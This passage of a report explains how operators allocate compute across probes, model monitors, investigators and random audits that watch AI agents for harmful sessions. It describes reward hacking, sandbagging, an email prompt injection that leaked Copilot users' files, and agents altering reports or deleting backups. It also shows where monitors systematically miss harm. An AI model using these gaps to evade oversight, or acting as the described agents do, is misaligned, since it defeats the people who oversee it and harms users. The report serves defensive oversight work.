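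With an upper threshold, the simple product no longer gives the recall, because the operator has to add the harmful sessions that the probe flags directly to those that the full check catches in the middle range. Suppose the example's 1,000 highest-scoring sessions include three of the ten harmful ones, and the probe flags all 1,000 directly. The full check catches an average of 4.5 of the remaining five escalated harmful sessions, so the total rises from 7.2 to 7.5 a day. But the 997 harmless sessions at the top become false alarms, raising the daily number from about 500 to almost 1,500. In return, the operator saves only 1,000 full checks.

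The example's operator should therefore leave out the upper threshold. An upper threshold makes more sense where harmful requests are common among the highest scores, or where a false alarm does little harm. OpenAI serves its GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra models with activation classifiers that monitor sensitive subjects and can intervene. When Sol's cybersecurity safeguards interfere with harmless work, users of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex can easily retry the prompt on a less capable model. They get a somewhat worse answer after a short delay, and no reviewer has to deal with the mistake.

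### When the screen finds too much

Escalation relies on most sessions being harmless, which isn't always true. Goodfire, which sells tools for examining the inside of AI models, tested three open models on three sets of agent tasks in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) and found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of attempts. Reward hacking means earning the reward for a task without doing what the developer wanted, for example by copying a stored solution or manipulating the grader.

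To find an internal sign of this behaviour, the researchers compared a model's average activations on two groups of simple, artificial code examples. The difference gave them a direction in the model's activations. They then searched ordinary internet text for passages that produced strong activations in that direction. One passage was about computer makers designing machines to do well on speed tests, and another was about a program that cheated by hiding information it would need later. This suggests that the direction represents cheating in general and not some quirk of the code examples.

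Goodfire reports that its probes worked well on data outside their training set and caught reward hacking that language-model monitors missed when they read the chain of thought. In a cascade, a full check that relies on the written reasoning could therefore override a probe's correct result. Combining the two scores, as Anthropic does, makes that less likely.

But a cascade can't ration checks when half of all sessions are bad. If 500,000 of the example's million sessions involved reward hacking, a screen that escalated 50,000 could catch at most a tenth of the bad ones. An operator would do better to use the probe's scores directly to estimate how common the problem is and find which tasks produce it. Goodfire proposes pausing training runs while a hack is in progress and repairing the faulty or impossible tasks that encourage cheating. Repairing one task can prevent thousands of bad sessions,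 so a few full checks on each suspicious task may be enough.

### Adding more stages

Even a selective screen can escalate more transcripts than a strong model can read. Goodfire notes that a recent Anthropic investigation of security incidents covered 481 million transcripts. A probe that escalated 5% of them would require about 24 million full checks. An operator can reduce that number by placing a mid-priced monitor between the probe and the full check.

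Suppose the example's operator lowers the probe's threshold until it escalates 10% of sessions and 88% of the harmful ones. A small language model then reads those 100,000 sessions at 0.1 units each. It passes on a fifth of them, including 95% of the harmful sessions that it receives, and the full check reads the remaining 20,000:

1,000 + 10,000 + 20,000 = 31,000 units.

Recall is 88% × 95% × 90%, or about 75%. The operator catches slightly more than with two stages and uses 20,000 fewer units, because the small model makes a lower probe threshold practical.

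OpenAI has built a longer sequence for its internal use. In August 2026, it announced that it was expanding its monitoring of models' written reasoning, citing a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence that its Astra model might reach OpenAI's critical threshold for cyberattack skills. By the end of October, the company had four automated layers in front of its human responders, with an investigative agent after the probes and the model-based reviewer.

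An investigation can establish facts that a review cannot. A reviewer that only reads a session may see an agent use a password but have no way of knowing whether it had permission. An AI investigator with the right access could look up who issued the password and what else the agent did with it. This can take far more compute than generating the session did, so an operator can investigate only the few sessions that remain after less compute-intensive stages have filtered out the rest.

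Losses also build up from stage to stage. If each of five stages passed on 90% of the harmful sessions that reached it, the five together would pass on only 59%. Testing each stage alone can therefore make the system look better than it is. OpenAI says it tests its monitoring on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current internal traffic. In such tests, an operator should follow each test case from the first probe to the human reviewer at the end, and record where it dropped out.

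The first stage can screen for a topic instead of for harm. Cunningham and colleagues describe an OpenAI safeguard whose first tier only decides whether a conversation concerns biology. A topic is easier to recognise than a harmful purpose, so this kind of screen should miss little within its subject. However, it escalates more sessions when the subject is common, and would escalate almost all of them on a service for biology students.

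### Harm that the screen cannot detect

A screen tends to miss the same kinds of harm each time, so the two harmful sessions that the example's probe misses each day are not a random fifth of all the harmful sessions.

Suppose eight of the ten harmful sessions involve stealing data, and in the other two an agent quietly changes figures in a financial report. If the probe was trained on examples of theft, it may escalate all eight thefts and neither of the altered reports. The cascade's overall recall is still 72%, but its recall for altered reports is zero and will stay there until someone changes the screen. Fully checking a random tenth of sessions would catch one altered report about every five or six days.

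The operator's records can hide the gap. Every confirmed case comes from an escalated session, so the records fill up with thefts. If the operator trains the next probe on those cases, it will become better at finding theft but no better at finding altered reports. Recall calculated from the same cases would be too high for the same reason. Only full checks on sessions that the probe did not escalate can reveal what it misses, so a cascade also needs a random audit sample.

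The published probes all have narrow targets, such as weapons, cyberattacks or reward hacking. Kramár and colleagues also report that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them. High recall on known attacks can therefore overstate how well a probe will do once people try to evade it.

Running several probes takes little compute, but the full checks they trigger take much more. If five probes each escalated a different 5% of sessions, they would require 250,000 full checks a day, two and a half times the example's whole budget. To stay within that budget, each probe could escalate only 1.9% of sessions and would miss more of the harm it was built to find. Adding a probe for a rare harm can therefore weaken the protection against a common one.

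### Setting the threshold and checking it again

The budget limits how low an operator can set the escalation threshold. In the example, running the probe leaves 99,000 units, enough to escalate 9.9% of sessions. Reviewers' time also limits escalation. If each flag takes ten minutes, twenty full-time reviewers can handle 960 a day. With a false-positive rate of 1% on escalated sessions, they could keep up with about 95,000 full checks a day. If the rate were 3%, they could keep up with only about 32,000, and the operator could escalate no more than 3.2% of sessions.

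Within those limits, the choice depends on how quickly the screen's recall rises as it escalates more. These invented figures have a typical shape:

| Share escalated | Screen's recall | Total cost in units | Harmful sessions caught per day | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% | 11,000 | 5.0 | 100 |
| 5% | 80% | 51,000 | 7.2 | 500 |
| 9.9% | 88% | 100,000 | 7.9 | 990 |
| 20% | 94% | 201,000 | 8.5 | 2,000 |

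Raising escalation from 1% to 5% uses 40,000 more units and catches 2.2 more harmful sessions a day, while raising it from 5% to 9.9% uses another 49,000 and catches only 0.7 more. Stopping at 5% gives the operator most of the benefit and leaves 49,000 units for other checks, including random ones.

To find the threshold that escalates 5% of sessions, the operator can run the probe on 10,000 randomly chosen recent sessions and take the 500th-highest score. Because of sampling error, the true share will probably be between 4.6% and 5.4%, or 46,000 to 54,000 full checks a day. The sample has to come from the service's own traffic, because a threshold based on a public collection of chats could escalate far more than 5% of sessions on a service for programmers.

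Measuring recall requires a set of harmful sessions that the developers did not use for training. If the probe escalates 80 out of 100, its true recall on sessions of that kind could plausibly be between 71% and 87%. If the full check catches 90% of the harmful sessions it receives, the cascade's recall could be between 64% and 78%. The operator should also measure recall separately for each kind of harm and for short and long sessions, since a good average can hide a kind that the probe never escalates.

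Before letting the cascade block anything, the operator can run it in the background on live traffic, as Anthropic did for a month, and compare the number of escalations and flags with the forecast. After launch, the share of sessions escalated is the easiest figure to watch, because the operator can calculate it every hour without labelling any sessions. If it rises from 5% to 7%, the service needs 20,000 more full checks a day. The cause could be a wave of misuse, a new group of customers or longer sessions, so the operator should read some of the extra sessions before raising the threshold to save money. The operator should also investigate a sudden fall, which may mean the probe has stopped working.

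Before switching to a new model, the operator should retrain the probe, choose the threshold again from fresh traffic and repeat the recall test, even if the share of sessions escalated stays the same. The new model's activations will differ, so the old probe may still escalate 5% of sessions, but those may not be the sessions that need review.

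## Deciding which sessions deserve the expensive check

An agent that can delete a company's database can do far more damage than a chatbot discussing recipes, and a full check of a long agent session costs more than one of a short chat. An operator who wants to prevent as much harm as possible has to weigh these differences, which a single escalation threshold ignores by treating sessions with the same score alike.

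### What a full check is worth

A full check prevents harm only if the session is harmful and the check catches it. Its expected value is the probability of harm, multiplied by the check's recall and by the severity, meaning the amount of harm a catch would prevent. Dividing by cost gives the value of each unit of compute:

value per unit = (probability of harm × severity × recall) / cost of the check

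The operator should check the sessions where each unit of budget prevents the most harm first, then continue in descending order until the budget runs out. If a plan uses a unit on a session worth 0.01 per unit and leaves out one worth 0.03, moving that unit would prevent an extra 0.02 of harm. The best plan leaves no such improvement to make, so every checked session is worth at least as much per unit as every unchecked one. The last check may not fit the budget exactly, but this hardly matters with thousands of checks. The value per unit at the cutoff is the harm that one more unit of budget would prevent, which economists call the budget's shadow price.

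The same rule solves an older problem about finding an object hidden in one of several boxes. The boxes take different times to search, and the searcher can overlook the object even in the right box. *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games* (Lidbetter, 2025) traces the solution to work by Blackwell and Black in the 1960s. For each box, the searcher multiplies the probability that the object is there by the chance of spotting it if it is there, then divides by the search time. The searcher should next search the box with the highest result. After a failed search, the probability for that box falls and the box moves down the ranking.

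An operator can use the same cutoff to decide when to check a session twice. If a full check with 90% recall finds nothing, the probability of harm falls to about a tenth of its original value. A second check is then worth about a tenth as much as the first, or less if it tends to miss the same things, so it is justified only for sessions that started at more than ten times the cutoff.

The rule assumes that changing which sessions are checked doesn't change which sessions contain harm. That is reasonable for accidents and careless misuse, but not for an adversary who can react to the change.

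### Ranking by likelihood ratio

Operators rarely know the probability that a session is harmful. They can more easily estimate a likelihood ratio, which is how much likelier a score is to come from a harmful session than from a harmless one. The example's screen gives these ratios:

| Sessions, from the highest score down | Share of all harmful sessions | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 55% | 55 |
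| Next 4% | 25% | 6.3 |
| Next 4.9% | 8% | 1.6 |
| Next 10.1% | 6% | 0.6 |
| Remaining 80% | 6% | 0.075 |

If the operator can run a fixed number of full checks, each at the same cost, checking the sessions with the highest likelihood ratios will reach the largest number of harmful sessions. This follows from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. The lemma implies that if only a certain share of harmless sessions may be checked, no method reaches more harmful sessions than checking every session above some likelihood ratio. Almost all of the example's sessions are harmless, so fixing the number of full checks nearly fixes the share of harmless sessions that receive one.

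The proof is another swap argument. Any other selection with the same number of harmless sessions replaces some sessions above the cutoff with sessions below it. The two groups contain equally many harmless sessions, but the group above the cutoff has more harmful sessions for each harmless one, so the swap selects fewer harmful sessions. *The Shadow Price of Power* (2009) gives an economic version, in which the cutoff is the price of finding more of the wanted cases.

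Ranking warning signs by the ratio can give a different order from ranking them by how many harmful sessions show them. Suppose 60% of harmful sessions and 30% of harmless ones involve a password, while 10% of harmful sessions and 0.1% of harmless ones involve switching off a log. The password sign covers six times as many harmful sessions, but its ratio is 2, compared with 100 for the log sign. If the operator spends all 100,000 checks on password sessions, they will catch two of the ten harmful sessions on average. If they check the thousand or so log sessions first and spend the rest on password sessions, they will catch three on average, assuming no session shows both signs.

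Another method is to send on the sessions about which the screen is least certain, but this can waste full checks, because a session that is hard for the screen may be just as hard for the full check. *Multi-Stage Classifier Design* (Trapeznikov, Saligrama and Castañón, 2012) studied this problem for systems such as airport security, where a slower scanner follows a fast one. The best rule is to use the next stage only when the expected cost of deciding now exceeds the expected cost of going on, including any mistakes the later stages will make. In a simulation where the two stages measured different things, passing on the cases closest to the first stage's decision boundary did much worse than this rule.

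The lemma gives every catch equal weight. Neyman and Pearson compared balancing two kinds of error to deciding how many judges' votes should be needed to convict a prisoner, which depends on the punishment and the danger of releasing a criminal. They left that balance to the investigator, and an operator likewise has to decide how severe each kind of harm is.

### Three streams on one budget

Suppose the example service consists of chats, coding agents, and agents with access to production systems (the live systems a business depends on). The figures are invented, but they keep the earlier totals of a million sessions, ten of them harmful, and a million units to check them all. Recall is 90% throughout.

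| | Chat | Coding agents | Production agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions per day | 900,000 | 95,000 | 5,000 |
| Units per full check (reflects session length) | 0.5 | 5 | 15 |
| Units to check the whole stream | 450,000 | 475,000 | 75,000 |
| Harmful sessions per day | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Severity of each harmful session | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Harm prevented per 1,000 units | 0.012 | 0.057 | 1.2 |

The ten harmful sessions cause 136 points of harm a day. With 100,000 units of compute and no screen, the operator could give each stream a third of the compute, check the same share of sessions in every stream, or use each unit where it would prevent the most harm.

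| Plan | Chat coverage | Coding coverage | Production coverage | Harmful sessions caught | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of compute | 7% | 7% | 44% | 1.0 | 42 |
| Checks by volume | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.9 | 12 |
| By marginal value | 0% | 5% | 100% | 1.0 | 91 |

All three plans catch about one harmful session a day, but the plan based on marginal value prevents more than seven times as much harm as the plan based on volume. An operator who reports only the number of catches would see almost no difference between them.

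Production agents come first only because each catch there prevents a hundred times as much harm as a catch in chat. A production session is 30 times as likely to be harmful as a chat, but checking it also costs 30 times as much, so the two streams yield the same number of catches per unit of cost. Coding agents yield about half as many.

Dividing the compute in proportion to the number of sessions would be a mistake, because it would prevent only 2.2 points of harm. Chat would get 90,000 units, and production agents would get 500, enough to check 33 of their 5,000 sessions.

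### Using the streams and the scores together

The operator can combine both kinds of information by multiplying a stream's value per unit by the session's likelihood ratio. A chat in the top 1% of scores is worth 0.012 × 55 = 0.66 per 1,000 units, more than ten times as much as an average coding session. A production session in the lowest 80% is worth 0.09.

If the screen works equally well in every stream, the best use of the 99,000 units left after screening is to check the top 1% of chats, the top 9.9% of coding sessions and about 63% of production sessions. That prevents 114 points of harm a day. Checking the top 9.9% of each stream would prevent 108. With a good screen and this many units, adjusting for stakes therefore adds only about 6%.

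Adjusting for estimated stakes matters more on a small budget. With 20,750 units, including screening, the operator could check the top fifth of production sessions and the top 1% of coding sessions, which would prevent 99 points of harm. Using the same budget to check an equal share of every stream would prevent about 75.

### More checks or more people to act on flags

A flag can prevent harm only after a person or an automatic safeguard acts on it. If the people who review flags are already overloaded, running more checks can reduce the number of harmful sessions they find.

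In the original example, escalating 5% of sessions produced about 507 flags a day, of which 7.2 were correct. Suppose the reviewers can handle only 250 flags a day and take them in random order. They will find about 3.5 harmful sessions. If the operator escalates 9.9% of sessions instead, which requires 49,000 more checks, flags rise to 998 but correct flags rise only to 7.9. The same reviewers will then find about two harmful sessions.

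Reviewing the other 257 flags at the 5% level would take 43 staff hours a day. At $60 an hour, that costs about $2,600 and catches 3.7 more harmful sessions, or roughly $700 each. Extra checks would use 70,000 units for each additional catch, even if reviewing the new flags were free, so they would be the better purchase only if a full check cost less than about one cent. Once reviewers can handle every flag, hiring more adds nothing, and any further money should go to checks.

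*Combining Cost-Constrained Runtime Monitors for AI Safety* (Hua et al., 2025) uses the Neyman-Pearson lemma to divide a budget between monitoring and intervention, and reports substantially higher recall than a simple baseline.

Reviewers should also take flags in order of expected harm prevented per minute of review. Some flags take much longer to review than others. In an example from Srikumar and Nguyen, a bank's agent may have broken a compliance rule, and the reviewer has to decide whether its judgement was defensible or discriminatory. That takes banking expertise, and reviewers who have it cost more than general reviewers. Operators also can't count on working reviewers harder, since Srikumar and Nguyen cite a 71% burnout rate among staff in security operations centres.

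### How well simple signals rank real sessions

The ratios in the example are invented, and published tests of signals that take little compute have found lower ratios on agent sessions. *Signals* (Chen, Hafeez and Paracha, 2026) tests a method, developed at the cloud company DigitalOcean, that needs no model calls. The method uses fixed rules to detect signs such as a user rephrasing a request, a tool call that returns nothing, or an agent repeating the same call. It also detects thanks and confirmations of success, because the aim is to find sessions developers can learn from.

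The researchers used each of three methods to select 100 sessions from a benchmark in which agents serve airline and retail customers simulated by language models. Three annotators judged each session without knowing which method had selected it. They called a session informative if it gave a developer enough evidence for at least one plausible idea about improving the agent.

| How the researchers chose sessions | Informative | Informative among failed tasks | Informative among successful tasks |
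|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 54% | 76% | 41% |
| At least ten user messages | 74% | 84% | 50% |
| Signals | 82% | 96% | 67% |

Choosing by signals clearly beat choosing at random. Its lead over choosing by conversation length was not statistically significant overall (p = 0.232), so length is worth trying first as a baseline. But failures made up 70% of the length sample, compared with 52% of the signal sample and 37% of the random one. When Chen and colleagues adjusted all three samples to the random sample's share of failures, signals scored 78% and length 63%, so the signals found something beyond obvious failures. The annotators agreed only moderately on what counted as informative, which makes small differences hard to interpret.

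These percentages are a poor direct guide to rare harm. More than half of the sessions were informative, so even a perfect method could not have done twice as well as chance. Odds allow a better comparison. The odds that a session was informative were 54 to 46 when sessions were chosen at random and 82 to 18 when they were chosen with signals, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 3.9. If the same ratio held for harm, choosing with signals would raise the share of harmful sessions among those checked from one in 100,000 to about one in 26,000.

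Signals of this kind did somewhat worse at predicting failure early. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) covers 1,576 runs by agents that use websites. When allowed to wrongly stop at most 20% of good runs, the best monitor based on visible behaviour detected about 44% of failing runs on each of two benchmarks, a ratio of 2.2 to that limit. It still matched or beat methods based on the model's own uncertainty at every limit tested. The example's probe has a ratio of 16 at the 5% threshold, so an operator relying on visible signals alone can expect a much weaker ranking.

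### When the estimates are wrong

Severity is the least certain number in the formula. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends more monitoring when an agent handles sensitive data or people's health, when its actions are hard to undo, and when it can choose its own tools or keep memories between sessions. These factors help an operator rank agents by severity, but they don't show whether one failure is ten or a hundred times as bad as another.

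Software can't yet reliably decide which sessions deserve the expensive check. Splunk, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, has a tool that ranks problems in agent sessions by a severity score. In Splunk's tests, the tool scored 91% on a combined measure of precision and recall for identifying the affected component and the type of problem, but the company says the severity assessments need separate validation.

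Rough guesses are often enough. In the example, production agents would still rank above coding agents unless the severity of their failures were below about 5, rather than the assumed 100. Coding agents would still rank above chat unless the severity of their failures were below about 2. An operator can test every pair of streams this way and refine only the estimates that might change the order. When two streams are almost equal in value, ranking them in the wrong order does little harm.

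When harm is irreversible, a failure is more severe, but checking after the fact is less useful. If catching a production agent's failures late could prevent only a tenth of the harm, checking all 5,000 sessions would prevent 9 points of harm instead of 90. A blocking check that cost four times as much but prevented all the harm in each session it covered would prevent 30 points, even though the whole budget would cover only a third of production sessions.

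Probabilities of harm cause a different problem, because they depend on how common harm is in the sessions used to test the monitor. A monitor is well calibrated if, say, one in a hundred of the sessions it scores at 1% is harmful. Developers often test monitors on sets in which half the sessions are harmful. If a monitor is calibrated on such a set, a score of 90% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9. The same evidence implies a probability of harm of about one in 17,000 for a chat in the example, and about one in 560 for a production session. An operator who reads both scores as 90% would treat the two sessions as equally likely to be harmful.

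An operator must know the base rate to correct for it, and estimating it requires reading many sessions when harm is rare. In the example, one in 6,250 of the sessions that the probe escalates is harmful. An operator who carefully read 10,000 of them would find 1.6 harmful sessions on average, and would find none about one time in five. With so few cases, the operator would struggle to tell a good estimate from one that is wrong by a factor of three.

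*On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023) distinguishes the chance of success a planner calculates from assumed probabilities from the true chance. If there were really 30 harmful coding sessions a day instead of the assumed three, spending by marginal value without a screen would still be the best plan, because production agents would remain worth more per unit. But it would prevent only 26% of all harm, while the operator's calculation would show 67%.

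Ranking also means that low-scoring sessions get few or no checks. The plan without a screen leaves all 900,000 chats unchecked, so it never tests the assumption that six chats a day are harmful. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their signals, which cannot identify a session that reads smoothly and looks ordinary but is factually wrong.

In the search for a hidden object, the rule corrects this automatically, because each failed look makes the other boxes relatively more promising and the searcher eventually opens them all. An operator faces new sessions every day and gets the same correction only by updating the estimates. At full coverage, the example's production stream should yield about 27 catches a month. If it yields none, the operator should conclude that the harm rate is far lower than assumed or that the check does not work, and reconsider the spending.

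Updating still requires some evidence from the neglected streams. Moving 10,000 units from coding agents to chat would allow checks on 20,000 randomly chosen chats. This would test an assumption about nine tenths of the service while reducing the harm the plan prevents by less than 1%.

### Tiers by stakes, or a check on everything?

Few companies will calculate a value for every session. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend the simpler approach of sorting agents into tiers by risk and monitoring the high-stakes ones more heavily. They compare letting the engineering budget decide to choosing which hospital patients to monitor by the price of the sensors. The example's three streams are tiers of this kind, and using them captures most of the available gain when there is no screen.

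Operators can put an agent in too low a tier when it can do more damage than its job suggests. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker email it instructions to leak a user's sensitive files. An operator who classed the assistant by its everyday work might have put it in the lowest tier. An agent's access and permissions are a better basis for its tier, but they change, so the tiers need regular review. Srikumar and Nguyen report that the share of agents' tools that can take actions such as editing files or moving money rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

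Srikumar and Nguyen argue that restricting what agents can do is no substitute for monitoring them, because restrictions work only for failures someone has predicted. The same objection applies to tiered monitoring, since a company that watches only its high-stakes agents has to predict where the serious failures will happen.

*The Tokenomics of Trust*, by Lacey, argues that companies should evaluate every session instead of sampling. Lacey writes for Splunk, which sells the small scoring models the article recommends. According to the article, teams commonly evaluate 10% of their traffic or less because a strong model costs nearly as much to run as the system it judges. The failures that matter are rare and unusual, so a small sample will usually miss them. Splunk's models cost about 97% less than a frontier model, so scoring every session would be affordable.

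Lacey is right about rare failures, but the claim that a 10% sample is too noisy to follow trends in quality is much weaker. A 10% sample of a million daily sessions would measure a 5% error rate to within about 0.14 percentage points. The claim would be fair for a service with only a thousand daily sessions, where the margin would be more than four points.

Lacey also gives no recall or false-positive rate for the small models on rare harm, and operators need those rates more than the price. If the models wrongly flagged 1% of sessions, scoring everything would produce 10,000 false alarms a day, which would take about 1,700 hours to review. Companies on the other side of the dispute also have something to sell. The 82% result appears in the documentation for Plano, a product that uses signals to choose which sessions to inspect.

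The two approaches can be combined in a cascade. A small model that uses 3% as many units per session as a full check could score all million sessions for 30,000 units. The remaining 70,000 units would cover full checks on 93% of the production sessions, or on a smaller share of them plus the most suspicious sessions elsewhere.

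## Sampling at random to find what the screen misses

In the running example's cascade, 950,000 sessions a day never reach the full check. Auditing a random sample of them lets the operator estimate how much harm gets past the probe. It also gives every session some chance of a full check, including those with a kind of harm the probe never escalates.

### The chance of catching repeated harm

If the operator fully checks a share *s* of sessions and the full check has recall *r*, the chance of catching any one harmful session is *s* × *r*. The chance of missing it is 1 − *s* × *r*, and the chance of missing all of *k* harmful sessions is that number multiplied by itself *k* times. So:

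chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − *s* × *r*)^*k*

If the operator checks a random 10% of sessions and the check has 90% recall, the operator has a 9% chance of catching any given harmful session. There must be 32 harmful sessions for the chance of catching at least one to reach 95%.

| Share of sessions sampled | Chance of a catch with 1 harmful session | With 10 | With 100 | Harmful sessions needed for a 95% chance |
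|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 9% | 60% | 332 |
| 5.2% | 4.6% | 38% | 99% | 64 |
| 10% | 9% | 61% | over 99.9% | 32 |
| 50% | 45% | 99.7% | over 99.9% | 6 |

If an agent pads one expense claim every working day, a 10% random sample will expose it after about eleven working days on average, and the operator can then search the stored logs for the earlier claims. If an agent deletes a customer's only backup once, the sample will miss the deletion 91% of the time, and in the other 9% the check will find it only after the backup is permanently lost. Random sampling therefore works against misconduct that recurs, but the operator needs a blocking check every time an agent attempts an irreversible act.

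The harmful sessions counted in *k* must also share a cause that one catch would reveal, such as a single user or a fault in a model. If ten customers' agents each make an unrelated mistake, finding one does nothing about the other nine.

Sampling individual sessions is a better default than sampling users. If a user has 64 harmful sessions in a month, reading a random 5.2% of all sessions has a 95% chance of exposing that user. Drawing 5.2% of users and reading everything they did would expose the same user only about 5% of the time. Reading a user's whole month is still worth doing occasionally, because it can reveal a plan spread over sessions that each look harmless.

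The formula also assumes that the full check's misses are unrelated to each other. A check that always recognises nine equally common kinds of harm and never recognises the tenth also has 90% recall, but it would miss a thousand sessions of the tenth kind at any sampling rate. Hall and Thompson quote a finding from METR's investigation of agent transcripts that GPT-5.6 Sol "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reviewing. A monitor that accepts an agent's excuse in one session will probably accept it in the next. The operator should therefore have people, or a model from another developer, read a small part of the sample, including sessions that the full check has cleared.

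### What the leftover budget buys

The cascade catches 72% of harmful sessions for 51,000 units a day, which leaves 49,000 units of the example's budget. These pay for full checks on about 5.2% of the 950,000 sessions that the probe does not escalate. Two harmful sessions a day are among them:

2 harmful sessions × 5.2% coverage × 90% recall ≈ 0.09 caught per day.

That is about one every eleven days. By the earlier figures, using the same units to lower the probe's threshold would catch another 0.7 harmful sessions a day, over seven times as many. If catches were the only aim, the operator should lower the threshold.

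But those figures hold only if the operator already knows how much harm lies just below the threshold. Lowering the threshold also catches little of the harm that the probe cannot recognise. If the two sessions missed each day both involve altered financial reports, as in the earlier example, only the random sample will find any of them. It will find the first after 11 days on average, and within 32 days with 95% probability. That first catch is valuable mainly because the developers can then train the probe on altered reports. A blind spot of this size lets through 730 harmful sessions a year.

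According to a news report, OpenAI takes a random 5% of the activity that one layer of its internal monitoring has not flagged and sends it to the next layer. That is close to the rate in the example. If the next layer had 90% recall, it would have a 4.5% chance of catching any single harmful act that the earlier layer missed, and OpenAI would need about 65 related acts for a 95% chance of catching one. A model-based reviewer comes after the activation probes, so sending it a random sample of what the probes did not flag tests the probes. To learn what the reviewer misses, OpenAI also has to send the investigative agent some of the sessions the reviewer clears. A session that both the probes and the reviewer passed would reach the agent only if it were drawn at random twice, which at 5% each would happen to one session in 400.

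An operator can also look for missed harm by running a second screen that works differently from the first. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a screen at Anthropic that adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude states whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, whether Claude refused and how urgently a person should review the conversation. With caching, the assessment needs only a few new tokens. Since June 2026, the screen has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

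That is good evidence that a set of screens can miss a lot, but weaker evidence about how much the new screen misses. Zhang and colleagues found that self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a 1% false-positive rate. These shares leave out any harm that both methods missed. On the example service, a second screen with a 1% false-positive rate would require up to 10,000 extra full checks a day and leave 39,000 units for the random sample.

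### Too many flags for the reviewers

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the sample's 49,000 full checks raise 490 false alarms a day, and only about one flag in 5,300 is correct. Adding the cascade's 507 flags brings the total to almost 1,000 a day, slightly more than what twenty full-time reviewers can handle.

The operator could have an AI investigator examine each flag from the sample before a person does. At ten units per investigation, this would take about a tenth of the sample's budget. The investigator would have to dismiss nearly all the false alarms but keep the one correct flag that appears every eleven days, so the operator should first test it on sessions known to be harmful.

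An operator does not need to review individual flags when a harm is common and the goal is only to estimate its rate. Hall and Thompson tested AI auditors on agent transcripts that METR's human reviewers had labelled. At a 5% false positive rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging (deliberately doing badly to hide abilities). Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors look extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but do not seem feasible where an operator must catch nearly every case.

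An operator who knows the auditor's error rates can correct the share of sessions it flags:

true share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

If an auditor with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate flags 12.5% of a random sample, the true share is (12.5% − 5%) / (80% − 5%), or 10%.

The correction fails when harm is rare. In the example, chance alone moves the number of false alarms by about 43 a day in either direction, while the sample contains 0.09 correct flags. A small error in the assumed false-positive rate would distort the estimate even more, since a rate of 1.1% instead of 1% adds 49 false flags a day. When harm is this rare, the operator has to confirm every flag separately and count only the confirmed ones.

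Some checks will produce no result. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused to label the transcripts when Hall and Thompson tried them as auditors. An operator who records a refusal or a crash as a clean session will underestimate harm, especially if harmful material makes the monitor refuse. If the full check failed on half of all harmful sessions, the operator would find one in the sample every three weeks instead of every eleven days, and would think the probe was twice as good as it is. A different monitor or a person should retry each failed check, and the operator should report how many were never retried.

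### What a day without a find proves

In the example, the random sample finds nothing on about 91% of days. By the rule of three, if *n* random checks find nothing, the operator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. If the rate were exactly 3/*n*, the chance of *n* clean checks in a row would be about 5%, and it would be smaller at any higher rate.

For 49,000 checks, 3/*n* is about 61 per million. This limit applies to sessions that the full check would flag if it read them. Because the full check catches 90% of harmful sessions, the limit for all harmful sessions is 68 per million, or about 65 among the 950,000 that the probe does not escalate. The true number is two, so a day when the random checks find nothing is consistent with over thirty times as many missed harmful sessions as there are.

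This uses the detection formula in reverse. A 5.2% sample needs about 64 harmful sessions for a 95% chance of catching one, so if it catches none, there could still have been up to about 64. That number doesn't depend on the size of the service. With ten million sessions a day and the same 5.2% rate, the operator would run ten times as many checks and still couldn't rule out about 64 harmful sessions. To rule out more than ten flaggable sessions on a single day, the operator would have to sample about a quarter of all traffic.

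Results from clean days can be combined if nothing important changes between them. Thirty clean days in a row would mean 1.47 million checks that found nothing and, after correcting for recall, an upper limit of about two harmful sessions a day. In the example, the chance of a clean month is only about 6%. If the operator switched to a new model on day 20, the first twenty days would provide little evidence about the new model, and the upper limit based on the last ten would be about six a day.

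The upper limit rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n* if the *n* checks produce one confirmed find, and to about 6.3/*n* if they produce two.

Sampling all sessions at the same rate reveals particularly little about small groups of sessions. In the three-stream version of the service, agents with access to production systems account for 5,000 sessions a day. If the probe leaves 4,750 of them unescalated, a 5.2% sample includes 245. Even if none of those is flaggable, the rate could still be as high as 1.2%, or 58 flaggable sessions a day in the stream where each one does the most damage. The operator needs a much higher sampling rate there.

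### Sampling some sessions more than others

Stratified sampling means sorting sessions into groups and drawing at random from each group at its own rate. Engineers already do this to save storage. *Agent Trace Sampling*, a blog post about the cost of keeping agents' logs, recommends storing every run in which a tool returned an error or a safety filter fired, every unusually expensive run, and 1 to 10% of routine successes. One team in the post had stored every run, and its monthly bill rose from $12,000 to $81,000.

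The post also recommends choosing runs after they end, when their length, cost and any failures are known. An after-the-fact audit can use all of this to group the runs. For a blocking check, the operator has to choose earlier, with less information. Either way, the operator has to keep enough of the logs to sample from, and to search again after finding a problem.

In the example, the operator can group sessions by probe score. By the earlier figures, the 150,000 sessions just below the threshold contain 1.4 harmful sessions a day, and the 800,000 with the lowest scores contain 0.6. If the operator fully checks one in five of the first group and one in fifty of the second, the checks take 46,000 units a day and find a harmful session about every four days instead of every eleven.

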